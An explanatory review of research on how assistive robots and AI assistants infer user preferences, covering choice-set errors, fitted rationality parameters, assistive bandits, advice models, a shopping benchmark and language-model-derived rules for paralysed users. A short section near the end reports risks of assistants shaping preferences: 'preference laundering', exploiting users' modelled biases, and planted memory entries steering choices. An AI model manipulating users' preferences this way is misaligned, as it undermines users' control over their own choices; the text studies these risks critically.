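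Underestimating the user can also make the robot more confident than the ideal robot. If the robot leaves out the 100% spill for the same user and keeps the clean path, its belief in "spill" rises from 91% to 98%. The effect of an underestimate therefore depends on which options are missing.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses simulations to test what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Its introductory example is a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly coloured packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like bright packaging and high prices. In the experiments, a simulated person chose the best route available to them through a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred the person's rewards using either the correct set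 of available routes or a wrong one. The robot tended to be overconfident when its set was too small and the person's set contained the best route of all, and underconfident when its set was too large. This is the opposite of what Jonnavittula and Losey prove, probably because this robot used the Boltzmann model with room for error, so no single route could rule out a reward function.

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot then did. High regret was concentrated in a few cases. The worst occurred when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best route was one the robot wrongly thought the person could take. Regret could then be ten times the maximum for the neighbouring types of error, and in the extreme case the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences. An assistive robot could easily make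 this kind of error by assuming that a user can make a movement they cannot, while overlooking others they can.

### Inventing what the user might have done

A robot could try to learn the choice set by waiting for the user to reveal it. The trouble is that people who are teaching show their best work, and seldom demonstrate how badly things could go. Jonnavittula and Losey put an upper limit on the chance that the worst available path will turn up in N demonstrations. If K is the number of paths the user can show, and the rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is:

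1 − [(K − 2 + e^β) / (K − 1 + e^β)]^N

If the user can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the chance that they turn it over is at most about 1 in 149 per attempt. The chance that the robot sees this at least once in 50 demonstrations is therefore at most 29%.

A demonstration proves that a user can do something, but however long the robot watches, it can't conclude that they are unable to do what they never demonstrate. A user who spills from a cup fifty times may be unable to hold it level or may not care to, and the spills fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the robot needs an assumption that doesn't come from the user's behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

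Jonnavittula and Losey supply that assumption by treating each demonstration as roughly the limit of what the user can do. The robot then invents alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler than it, and adds them to the choice set. It produces them in three ways:

- **Noisier paths.** The robot adds small random bends to the recorded path, as if the user's hand had slipped on the joystick.
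- **Sparser commands.** It looks for a path close to the demonstration that needs less input from the user. If g(U) is the path that a series of joystick commands U produces, it minimises |demonstration − g(U)|² + λ × (total size of the commands)². A higher λ gives up more of the similarity in return for less effort.
- **Steadier commands.** It uses the same formula but penalises changes in the commands from one moment to the next, which favours paths the user could have made by holding the joystick still.

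The method works because it treats the user's effort as evidence of what they want. Suppose the user moves the cup sideways, stops to straighten it and then moves it again. The sparser alternative skips the straightening and spills more. Since the user took the trouble to straighten the cup, the robot infers that they care about keeping it level, and it can then hold the cup straighter than the user did. If the user could not straighten the cup, the alternatives would spill about as much as the demonstration, and the robot would learn little about what they wanted.

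The third kind of alternative, a steadier path, may be a poor choice for the people who most need the method. Most people find it easier to hold a joystick steady than to move it rapidly, but someone with a tremor makes rapid changes without trying and may be unable to hold it still. If the steadier path would also have spilled less, adding it to the choice set lowers belief in "upright", just as adding the clean path did in the coffee calculation. A therapist who knew about the tremor could tell the designer to leave that alternative out. Jonnavittula and Losey note only that the settings, such as λ, need tuning and may depend on the environment.

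### Ten students and a restricted joystick

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method in four environments, on simulated users with a range of values of β. In one, the user steered towards a goal but could see only nearby lava. In two others, the user balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft, with a limit on how often they could change their commands, to imitate human reaction times. In the last, the user had to get three racing cars round obstacles while controlling one car at a time. They compared the method with an ideal robot that knew the true choice set, a standard one that assumed the user could show anything, and one that considered only noisier paths.

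The robot that considered all three kinds of alternative recovered what the simulated users wanted from their flawed demonstrations. The standard robot was more confident than the ideal one, while both robots that underestimated the user were less confident. In these environments, the result about confidence held even though the users were not perfectly rational. Freedman and colleagues' grids show that it does not hold everywhere.

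Ten students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, then taught a real arm with seven joints using a joystick with only two axes. They demonstrated each of three tasks three to five times. In one, they dropped rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, which required the arm to rotate, but the joystick controlled only the position of its hand. In another, they stacked a marker while the experimenters added random noise to the arm's movements. In the third, the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

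The standard method reproduced what the students had shown, mistakes included. The method that considered only noisier paths also fell short. Jonnavittula and Losey's full method came closest to the true reward function and had the lowest regret, and its behaviour was close to the best possible. After seeing what each robot had learned, the students also rated the full method's robot higher on whether it had understood their aim and whether they would trust it and use it again. These differences were statistically significant.

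The experimenters could measure the error because they had set the tasks and so knew the true reward function. Nobody knows a real user's true reward function, but the students' ratings suggest that the user's own judgment could be used instead. Someone who cannot steer a cup across a table may still be able to watch the robot do it and judge whether it has learned what they want.

The study is weak evidence about disabled users, because Jonnavittula and Losey did not recruit participants on the basis of disability. The students' impairments came from the interface, were the same for everyone and ended with the session. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) compared people with and without spinal cord injuries and found that the groups differed in how they interacted with the robot, how the robot moved and how hard the task felt. The type of control interface also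 mattered.

Jonnavittula and Losey also gave the robot a list of the features that might matter, such as the angle of the cup, and it learned how much weight the user put on each. A robot without the cup's angle on its list could not have learned to keep the cup upright, however well it estimated the choice set. A better estimate of the choice set also would not account for a user's false belief about the controls, like the one Reddy found among the Lunar Lander players. If a user could straighten the cup but pushes the joystick the wrong way, the choice set includes the upright path even though the user fails to show it. In simulations, allowing for such false beliefs made it possible to infer rewards even from misguided demonstrations.

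### Fitting β to the user

In *shared control*, the user and the robot steer at the same time. The robot guesses which object the user is reaching for and helps to move the arm towards it, so it has to decide how much weight to give each command. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, used a single β of 0.045 for everyone, estimated in a pilot experiment, and tested the system on 12 able-bodied people. β depends on the units of reward, so the lower value here does not mean that these participants were less reliable than the user in the coffee example. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

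Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, went on to fit β to each user. Participants first steered the arm to known targets in a training task. Software then searched for the β that gave the lowest average *log-loss*, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct target. The penalty is large when the model is confident in the wrong target. For example, suppose there are two targets and a user's commands point to the right one 60% of the time. A model that assumes 60% reliability has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that assumes 90% has an average penalty of 0.98.

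The experimenters chose the targets, so they knew the user's goal and only had to estimate the errors. Knowing the goal gave them information that behaviour alone cannot provide, but this works only for users who can understand an instruction and are willing to follow it.

During use, the robot updates the probability of each target by Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior and allowing a 10% chance at each step that the user has changed their mind. It combines the user's commands with the arm's distance from each object. Its confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely targets. The robot gives no help when the gap is below 30 percentage points, and takes its maximum 70% share of the control when the gap is above 90.

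A wrong β can therefore make the robot steer towards the wrong target. With two targets and no other evidence, one command from a user who is right 60% of the time makes one target 60% likely and the other 40%. The gap is 20 points, so the robot waits. If it wrongly assumed the user was right 90% of the time, the gap would be 80 points and it would start steering at once, towards the wrong target four times in ten. Jain warns that helping someone towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping.

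The study included 24 people without motor impairments and 6 people with motor impairments: 4 with spinal cord injuries, 1 with muscular dystrophy and 1 with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick. The others used a sip-and-puff device, which the user controls by breathing in and out through a tube. Everyone performed three object-fetching tasks and one pouring and placing task, first without help and then with it. They also repeated each task, changing their goal partway through.

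Jain found that the robot inferred goals better with a β fitted to its own user than with values fitted to other people. The method also guessed the target better than earlier methods in many scenarios, and about as well in the rest. However, only three disabled people used each device, too few to show how much fitting β helps users with a particular condition.

A fitted β can also be low because the user has few commands to choose from. Jain's model scores each command by how closely it matches the direction in which the robot would move. A sip-and-puff user can move the arm along only one dimension at a time. If the cup is diagonally ahead, even the best available command is 45 degrees off, and the model treats the difference as the user's unreliability. The resulting low β makes the robot cautious, which may be sensible, but it reflects the limits of the input device as much as the reliability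 of the user.

### What studies with disabled users have found

In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024) replaced the single number with a more detailed response model. It distinguishes between the command that a user thinks will produce a movement, the command they try to give and the command that the device registers. Two people with spinal cord injuries followed prompts on a sip-and-puff device, and the researchers recorded, for example, how often an intended soft puff registered as a hard one. The robot used each user's record only when a command was about to cause a collision. It then substituted the command the user had probably meant, or blocked the movement if its estimate was too uncertain.

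Without help, a 40-year-old woman had two collisions in two attempts at fetching a cup from a shelf, and a 58-year-old man had eleven. Neither had any with help. Help also cut the man's average time by nearly 30%, but he completed the task in only one of two attempts with or without it. Both participants found the robot obstructive and were sometimes confused about what it was doing. To build their personal models, they had to name the command for a movement instead of using the arm naturally, which confused the woman enough to make her model unreliable. A response model fitted in an artificial test may not describe how the same person responds in everyday use.

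More recent work has confirmed that signals from disabled users are scarce. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, describes the control channels available to people with motor impairments as narrow, noisy and tiring, often too much so for fully manual control of an arm. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) found that ten adults with paralysis completed only about 41 of 153 planned comparisons between robot behaviours within a 30-minute limit. The researchers therefore favoured spoken reactions.

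Neither finding tests whether a robot should underestimate what a disabled user can do. Shankar and colleagues' participants watched videos of a robot instead of steering one. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen (2025) asked people with severe motor disabilities about everyday usability and the tasks they would want help with, but the participants in the follow-up study on the physical system had no motor impairments. A direct test would ask people with different conditions to teach the same task, and check whether each person can make the alternative movements the robot invents.

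## Helping a person who is still learning what they like

Someone new to a robotic feeding arm may be able to ask for any dish without yet knowing which they would like, unlike the students who taught the robot arm, who knew what they wanted but could not show it. A system that treats a new user's early requests as settled preferences can stop them from finding out what they like.

### The assistive bandit

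Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, turn this situation into a mathematical problem. A *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, is a set of N options with unknown average rewards, which a player can learn about only by trying them. In the assistive version, a person and a robot play together, and each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on what they have tried so far and how rewarding it was.
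2. The robot sees the request and chooses which option the person gets. It remembers all earlier requests and choices, but never observes a reward.
3. The person tries that option and feels its reward, which varies randomly around the option's average.

The robot starts with a prior over the options' rewards and tries to minimise regret, which here means the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. With μ* for the best option's average reward and μ(t) for the average reward of the option chosen in round t:

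Regret after T rounds = sum of (μ* − μ(t)) over rounds 1 to T

Suppose a woman uses a feeding arm that can serve soup or porridge. She will enjoy one 80% of the time and the other 40%, but does not yet know which is which. She asks for the same dish again if she enjoyed the last helping, and for the other dish if she did not. The arm serves what she asks for, and her first three requests are soup, soup and porridge.

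Suppose a robot assumes that she already knows her favourite and asks for it 80% of the time. It counts two requests for soup and one for porridge. Each request multiplies the odds of the requested food by 4, so the robot concludes that soup is 80% likely to be her favourite. A robot that knows how she chooses ignores the first request, because she had not tasted anything yet. From the other two, it infers that she enjoyed the first helping of soup but not the second. This has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if soup is her favourite and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if it is not, so soup is only 40% likely to be her favourite.

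### When help can succeed

People with settled preferences are easy to help in this model, even if they often ask for the wrong thing. The robot can simply serve whatever they have requested most. If they ask for the better of two options with probability f and the worse one with probability g, Chan and colleagues prove that:

expected total regret ≤ (difference in average reward) / (√f − √g)²

For two dishes whose average rewards differ by 0.4, the limit is 1 if the person names the better dish 90% of the time and about 20 if they name it 60% of the time. This limit stays the same however long they use the arm.

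When a person is still learning what they like, the robot cannot keep total regret below a fixed limit. Even a person choosing alone with the best possible strategy would have regret that kept growing slowly (with the logarithm of the number of rounds), and the robot never has more information than that person. But the robot can still make the average regret per round shrink towards zero if the person asks most often for whichever option has gone best so far. It serves the most requested option in most rounds and uses the rest to make sure the person tries every option. These trials become rarer but never stop.

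Without the extra trials, the robot can leave the person stuck with an option they like less. Suppose someone knows that they enjoy 60% of cups of tea, but not that they would enjoy 80% of cups of coffee. They try one coffee, dislike it and ask for tea. Once the robot serves only tea, they learn nothing more about coffee, so they keep asking for tea, and the robot treats every request as further evidence that tea is their favourite. From then on, they enjoy one fewer drink in every five, on average. A learner's mistakes can reinforce themselves in this way instead of cancelling out over time, as random mistakes tend to.

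The robot avoids the trap by sometimes serving coffee to a person who asked for tea. The model includes no penalty for this, but in a care home it would mean overriding a clear request.

### Why a better learner can be harder to help

The woman's rule for choosing dishes, known as *win-stay-lose-shift*, is a poor strategy for someone choosing alone. Because she abandons her favourite after every bad helping, she would eat the worse dish at about a quarter of her meals for as long as she followed the rule. A more careful person would track how often they had enjoyed each dish and not let one bad helping change their mind.

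Her rule is ideal for the robot, however, because the robot can tell from each request whether she enjoyed the last helping, and it can keep the averages that she does not. Chan and colleagues prove that when each reward is either good or bad, a robot can help such a person do as well as someone who feels the rewards directly and follows the best possible strategy. The robot learns less from the careful person's requests. After twenty good helpings of soup, one bad helping does not change what they ask for, so the robot never finds out about it. The careful person can therefore do worse than her when both have the robot's help, even though they do better alone.

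The requests don't have to be sensible. Someone who asked for the first option after every good experience and the second after every bad one would be just as easy to help. So for a user who finds choosing difficult, a reliable nod or grimace after each spoonful might help the robot more than a request.

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every robot. If its chance of picking a wrong option is at most f, the requests so far must contain a minimum amount of information about which option is best:

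information in the requests ≥ (1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits

One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With four options and an error rate of 5%, the requests must contain at least 0.9 bits of information. A user who always repeats the last option they heard provides none, so no robot could achieve that error rate from their requests. With two options, the formula gives a minimum of zero or less, so it rules nothing out.

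The experiments used simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist each of five kinds of learner, and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. They also tested networks trained on people with settled preferences. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained on that kind of learner | Robot trained on settled preferences |
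|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options they know little about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

People using win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 with the right robot, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Near-optimal people did slightly worse with help because the robots were imperfectly trained, since a robot could always have copied their requests. Across strategies, regret with help was lower when the first five requests contained more information about the best option (correlation of −0.82).

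In another version, the robot could choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained robot first tried the options evenly on the person's behalf, then watched what they chose, and finally settled on the option it estimated was best. A robot trained on people with settled preferences skipped the first stage.

All of this depends on knowing how the person learns. A robot trained on the third kind of learner in the table reduced the reward of the first kind by 2.18. The simulated strategies are also much simpler than the ways people learn, and Chan and colleagues leave testing with more realistic ones to future work.

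### Treating a learner as settled

A robot that makes a wrong assumption about how a person learns can end up with a worse estimate of what they like than if it had ignored their requests. For three of the five kinds of learner, a robot that assumed the person's preferences were settled had a worse estimate of the rewards after five requests than the prior it started with.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found the same problem in tasks with several steps, where the person may also be learning how their actions affect the world. A simulated person moved around a five-by-five grid containing two rewards and a hole. The observer considered 25 possible reward functions and initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer that assumed the learner had finished learning had barely raised that probability.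 Treating a person who had finished learning as a learner was about as damaging.

The inferences were worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Correcting for learning therefore matters most when someone is new to a situation. Giles and Chan say this supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. Rehearsal may not be enough for a user with memory loss, who may forget earlier trials and so remain at the early stage.

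The exact form of the learning model mattered less. Giles and Chan varied one setting of the learning process on a scale from 0 to 1. When its true value was 0.5, observers that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Chan and colleagues' robots were more sensitive to errors in the learning model, probably because their learners used different strategies instead of variations on one. Their robots also acted on their inferences, so a mistake could change what the person learned next.

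A learner can reveal more about what they like than a settled person. In Giles and Chan's example, one action produces an apple and the other a banana, but the outcome is sometimes switched. If switches happen half the time, the choice of action makes no difference, and a settled apple lover who knows this has no reason to prefer either. A learner who likes apples but doesn't know this will tend to repeat an action that produced an apple and avoid one that produced a banana, so an observer who sees the fruit can work out which they like. When switches are rare, the settled person reveals more.

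### Advice the user can refuse

An assistant can also suggest an option and leave the choice to the user. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an assistant that knows neither the user's reward function nor their biases when it starts. It has a prior over both and updates it each time the user accepts or ignores a suggestion. Their response model assumes that the user first thinks of an action of their own, then compares it with the suggestion:

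P(switch to the suggestion) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of the suggestion − value of the user's own idea)))

Both values reflect the user's own view, so a bias can make the user refuse good advice. An assistant that ignores this possibility would conclude that the user disliked the suggestion.

A system that acts in the user's place has to be more cautious than one that makes suggestions, because nobody will stop it from carrying out a bad idea. In the earlier example of the old letters, throwing them out had an expected loss of 3 and keeping them 1.4, so the assistant had to keep them. Now suppose it can suggest throwing them out, and the owner gives the right answer 90% of the time. The expected loss of suggesting it is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.44, so the suggestion is well worth making, even though throwing the letters out without asking was too risky.

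The advantage disappears if the user cannot reliably refuse. An owner who agrees to everything would lose the letters whenever they wanted to keep them, which brings the expected loss back to 3. With these numbers, the suggestion is better than keeping the letters without asking only if the owner answers correctly more than 68% of the time. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could make people follow bad advice, and propose including those biases in the model.

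They tested the method on simulated users with two tasks. In the first, the user planned a day trip by choosing from 100 places of interest. About half the users had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. From the eighteenth interaction onwards, users who received advice had better trips than those whose assistant learned their preferences and then took over. Users whose assistant could both advise and act had better trips from the eighth interaction, partly because the assistant could bypass the anchoring bias, but they could no longer stop it if it acted badly. Assistants that assumed every user had the bias, or that none did, performed worse than one that inferred whether the user had it.

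In the second task, the user decided how much of three products to make over 50 periods. The average total rewards were:

| Type of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Hands control back only when uncertain | 163.1 |
| Watches the user, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advises and sometimes acts | 175.0 |
| Advises only | 185.5 |
| Takes over knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice achieved almost as much as automation with perfect knowledge of the user's values, but the user had to make all 50 decisions. When the user could make only a few decisions, the best policy was to automate from the prior without consulting them. This matters for people who tire quickly, like the adults with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study.

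The simulated users also followed the same response model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they think it unlikely that a model of a real person would be perfect.

### Suggestions that are too hard to judge

A person may refuse a good suggestion because it would take too much effort to work out whether it is good. For example, someone with a brain injury might be able to judge one new outing but not a new plan for the whole week. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this effort to the response model:

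P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (V − ρ × g(d))))

V is how much the user would gain from the suggestion, and d is how far it departs from the current situation. The function g converts that distance into the effort of judging the suggestion, ρ is how much that effort matters to this user, and κ, like β, is how reliably the user picks the better response. The user will probably accept the suggestion if the gain outweighs the effort of judging it.

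In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals d and the effort equals d². The last column below gives the Fisher information, which measures how much a single reply can teach the assistant about ρ:

| Size of the change (d) | Gain | Cost of judging it | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
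| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

A user's reply to a suggested change reveals little about how much they can handle if the change is small, because almost anyone can judge it easily, or very large, because almost everyone refuses it. Zhu and colleagues prove that if effort eventually grows faster than the gain as changes get larger, the user will always probably refuse the most informative suggestion. An assistant that only makes suggestions it expects the user to accept may therefore never learn how much the user can handle.

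They tested this on simulated users who had to reach their favorite of four destinations within five suggestions. When suggestions were hard to judge, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from each reply succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. The best assistant that looked only one step ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and one that always suggested the most valuable destination never succeeded. When suggestions were easier to judge, planning ahead did not help.

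A second task showed that the gain came from considering how the user's first reply would change the assistant's beliefs. An assistant that did this succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for one that looked equally far ahead but did not. The more successful assistant always began with a less valuable suggestion whose answer would show which goal the user preferred.

As in De Peuter and Kaski's study, the users were simulated and followed the assistant's response model. In that model, larger changes are harder to judge, but Zhu and colleagues expect the right measure to depend on the task. The model also omits the strain of refusing one suggestion after another, which could be considerable for a user who finds each one hard to judge.

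### Questions, examples and explanations

People sometimes cannot say what they prefer because they do not know what there is to have a preference about. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides product features into three types, following a distinction from economics. A person can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as somebody asks. They need to see examples before they know what they want from an *experience* feature, and they need an explanation before they can form a preference about a *credence* feature. Someone choosing a wheelchair cushion might know their budget but need to try different levels of firmness and have a therapist explain pressure relief.

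Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The features that needed explaining differed from person to person, so a designer could not identify them in advance for everyone. The researchers recruited the participants, who were mostly under 30, by word of mouth.

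Their benchmark, CoShop, tests whether language models can give this kind of help. A model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The shopper is based on a real customer, and the right answer is an item the customer bought or rated highly. The shopper can judge the recommendations only by features they learned about during the conversation.

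Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all of the shopper's preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper form them, the shopper picked the right item 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. The best score among the five models in any of the three product areas was 56%, though newer models may do better. The models failed because they did not explain technical features, although they asked many questions and showed examples. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

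When Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models the shopper's earlier ratings, both became less accurate in all three product areas. A record of past choices may contain little information about features the person had never considered.

### Finding a preference or creating one

An assistant that chooses what a person tries, sees or hears about may create the preference it appears to discover. If the feeding arm serves porridge ten times and the woman starts asking for it, the assistant can't tell from her requests whether she has discovered that she likes porridge or has grown used to it.

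The risk is greater if the assistant's owner benefits from the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own ends while appearing to serve their wishes. A feeding service could do this by encouraging a taste for whichever dish is cheapest to make.

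This problem cannot arise in Chan and colleagues' model, because the average reward of each option is fixed before the robot acts. Extra trials can correct a person's beliefs about porridge but cannot change how much they enjoy it. CoShop similarly fixes the right item before the conversation starts, so every preference a simulated shopper forms is correct by definition. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may revise a preference they had settled on, which their simulated shoppers never do. These assumptions make progress measurable but do not answer the objection.

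De Peuter and Kaski argue that advice leaves the user in control and has to be understandable enough to persuade the user. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a user's biases could exploit them to weaken the user's control. The right to refuse is a weak protection against gradual shaping, because a person whose tastes have already shifted has no reason to refuse. Approval is also a weak protection, since users sometimes rate conversations favourably even when those conversations could disempower them (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

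*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that no assistant can avoid influencing preferences, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. On this view, designers are responsible for how people come to want things as well as for whether they get them. The paper notes that many institutions accept deliberately shaping some preferences, such as those that arise from addiction or misinformation. But that exception could be dangerous for people with cognitive disabilities if carers too readily treat unusual wishes as symptoms.

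Storing a preference can make the influence last. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that AI assistants apply a saved preference to later questions that the user did not have in mind. After an outside source had planted a preference in the assistant's memory, two models chose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of answers. Neither model did this when the memory was neutral.

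A designer could test for some of this influence. The feeding arm could offer both dishes equally often, start different users on different dishes, and later stop its extra trials to see whether the preference lasts. If most users ended up preferring whichever dish they started with, the arm would be creating preferences at least as much as finding them. The people in Saracay and colleagues' study answered a single questionnaire, and the other experiments on learning and advice used simulated users, so none of this work shows how often systems create preferences in this way.

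## Language models as priors for assistive robots, and when the robot should ask

A person who is too tired to compare dozens of robot behaviours may still be able to say "that scared me, it's too fast!" after watching the robot once. Shankar and colleagues built a system that turns such remarks into rules for an assistive robot. A single remark leaves most of the rules unspecified, so a language model fills them in, using its general knowledge of people as a preference prior.

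### From a remark to a rule

The simplest approach is to translate the remark into a rule, such as "go slowly when approaching the user". In pilot tests, this caused severe logical errors. The rule can also leave out the reason for the remark. One person may want a slower robot because they cannot move out of its way in time, and another because a fast robot makes them feel unsafe. An earlier warning might be enough for the second person but would not help the first.

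The system starts with the remark, an interview about the user's diagnosis and equipment, a description of each phase of the task, and a list of the settings the robot can change. It then works in three steps:

1. **Interpretation.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, goes through the task one phase at a time. It sorts the interview and the remark into categories from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard that therapists use to describe what helps or hinders a person in daily life. These include the person's body and beliefs, their surroundings and their habits. For each setting, the model then writes a default, any exceptions and a reason.
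2. **Translation.** The same model turns these preferences into decision trees made of yes-or-no questions, with one tree for each setting.
3. **Checking.** The system repeats the first two steps ten times. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores each set of trees on whether every question tests a single condition, has separate yes and no branches, and leads to a setting the robot has. The robot gets the set with the highest score. If no set is perfect, the system stops and asks a person to review it.

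For the remark about speed, one tree might read "Is the robot approaching the user? If yes, low speed. If no, medium speed." The recorded reason might be that fast approaches make the user feel unsafe. A user or carer can read this and object to it, which would be much harder if the preference were stored in a neural network's weights.

### The study with ten adults

Shankar and colleagues tested the system with seven women and three men, average age 45, who had partial or complete paralysis. On a standard measure of functional independence, the participants averaged 48 out of 91 for movement. They averaged 34 out of 35 for communication and thinking, so they could judge the robot and explain their reactions.

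The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen and bringing them to a user. They then gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from the user and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each participant used three methods, in varying order: a questionnaire, remarks, and comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the remarks 6 minutes 16 seconds. Nobody finished the comparisons within the 30-minute limit. The remarks ranged from 4 to 226 words.

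Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers burdens such as mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. They rated remarks better than paired comparisons on every scale. The advantage over the questionnaire was much smaller. Remarks were less demanding mentally and physically, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute these higher averages to one participant who had just done the exhausting comparisons. They favour remarks partly because researchers would have to write a new questionnaire for every robot and task.

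The researchers checked the safety of the rules in several ways. Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the decision trees and found no errors. The researchers also inserted faults into 360 sets of trees, and GPT-5.1 scored them with 97% accuracy. Three occupational therapists judged that the final rules avoided practical risks and matched what the users had said. In 90% of cases, all three of their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. That figure measures agreement, not quality, and raters who gave only fours and fives would score 100%. Nobody ran the rules on a real robot, so the therapists were judging a written plan.

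The participants mostly thought the settings suited them and were willing to use the robot. But the study included only people who could speak or type. Shankar and colleagues warn that errors could spread through the system if a user relied on a more limited communication device.

### What the user said and what the model added

In the example about speed, the user supplied only a small part of the result:

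| Part of the rules | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The robot's speed was frightening | The user's remark |
| The problem arose as the robot approached | The model, which linked the remark to a phase of the task |
| The user needs to feel safe, rather than needing more time to move | The model, using the interview and the therapy framework |
| Medium speed the rest of the time | The model |
| How far away to stop and how often to make announcements | The model, since the remark mentioned neither |
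| The available speeds | The designers |

The system produces a full set of trees whether the remark is 4 words long or 226. The shorter the remark, the more the rules depend on the model's prior about people with that diagnosis.

This prior has no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how many remarks it would take to overturn it. The ten repetitions could have provided a rough measure of uncertainty. If seven versions slowed the robot only near the user and three slowed it everywhere, that would suggest the remark was ambiguous. But GPT-5.1 has instructions to ignore the clinical reasoning and score only the structure of the trees, so the robot receives one interpretation with no record of the others.

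The therapists would have liked a stronger prior. They marked the system down for not using a diagnosis to adjust settings before the user commented. Adjusting settings this way could help someone who can say very little, but it could also impose the wrong settings on someone who differs from others with the same condition.

Shankar and colleagues did not test the system with any of its stages removed. Running it on the interview alone would show how much difference the user's remark made. They also report no ratings of rules based on another person's remarks, so participants may have approved of the rules partly because they were sensible defaults.

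### Combining a push with a remark

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, put an explicit weight on language. Their method is for a user who physically corrects a robot and comments at the same time. It applies Bayes' rule with two response models, one for the push and one for the words:

P(θ | push, words) ∝ P(push | θ) × P(words | push, θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is the set of weights the user puts on features such as speed or distance. The term for the push is a Boltzmann model that compares the robot's planned path with the corrected one and allows for people's reluctance to make large corrections. The term for the words uses a language model's estimate of how much each weight should change, along with its confidence. The prior is centred on the robot's current estimate of θ. A language model also sets how firmly the prior holds each weight in place, so that the weights on features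 the remark concerns can change easily and the others hardly change.

The most probable new value of each weight then has a simple formula:

change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model estimates from the words. σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate, and Λ is how strongly the prior resists change. The result is a weighted average of μ and ΔΦ / Λ, the change the push would cause by itself. The push's share of the average is Λσ² / (Λσ² + 1), and the rest is the share of μ.

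Suppose a feeding arm comes too close to a man's face. He pushes it away and says "not so close to my face". The push increases the distance from his face by 1, and Λ for distance is 2, so the push alone would raise the weight on distance by 0.5. The language model suggests raising it by 2, with an uncertainty of 0.1. The final change is an average of the two in which the push has a share of 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%, so the weight on distance rises by 0.17 × 0.5 + 0.83 × 2 = 1.75.

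If he had only said "careful!", the model's suggestion would be more uncertain. If the suggestion stayed the same but its uncertainty rose to 2, the push would get a share of 4 / 5, and the change would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

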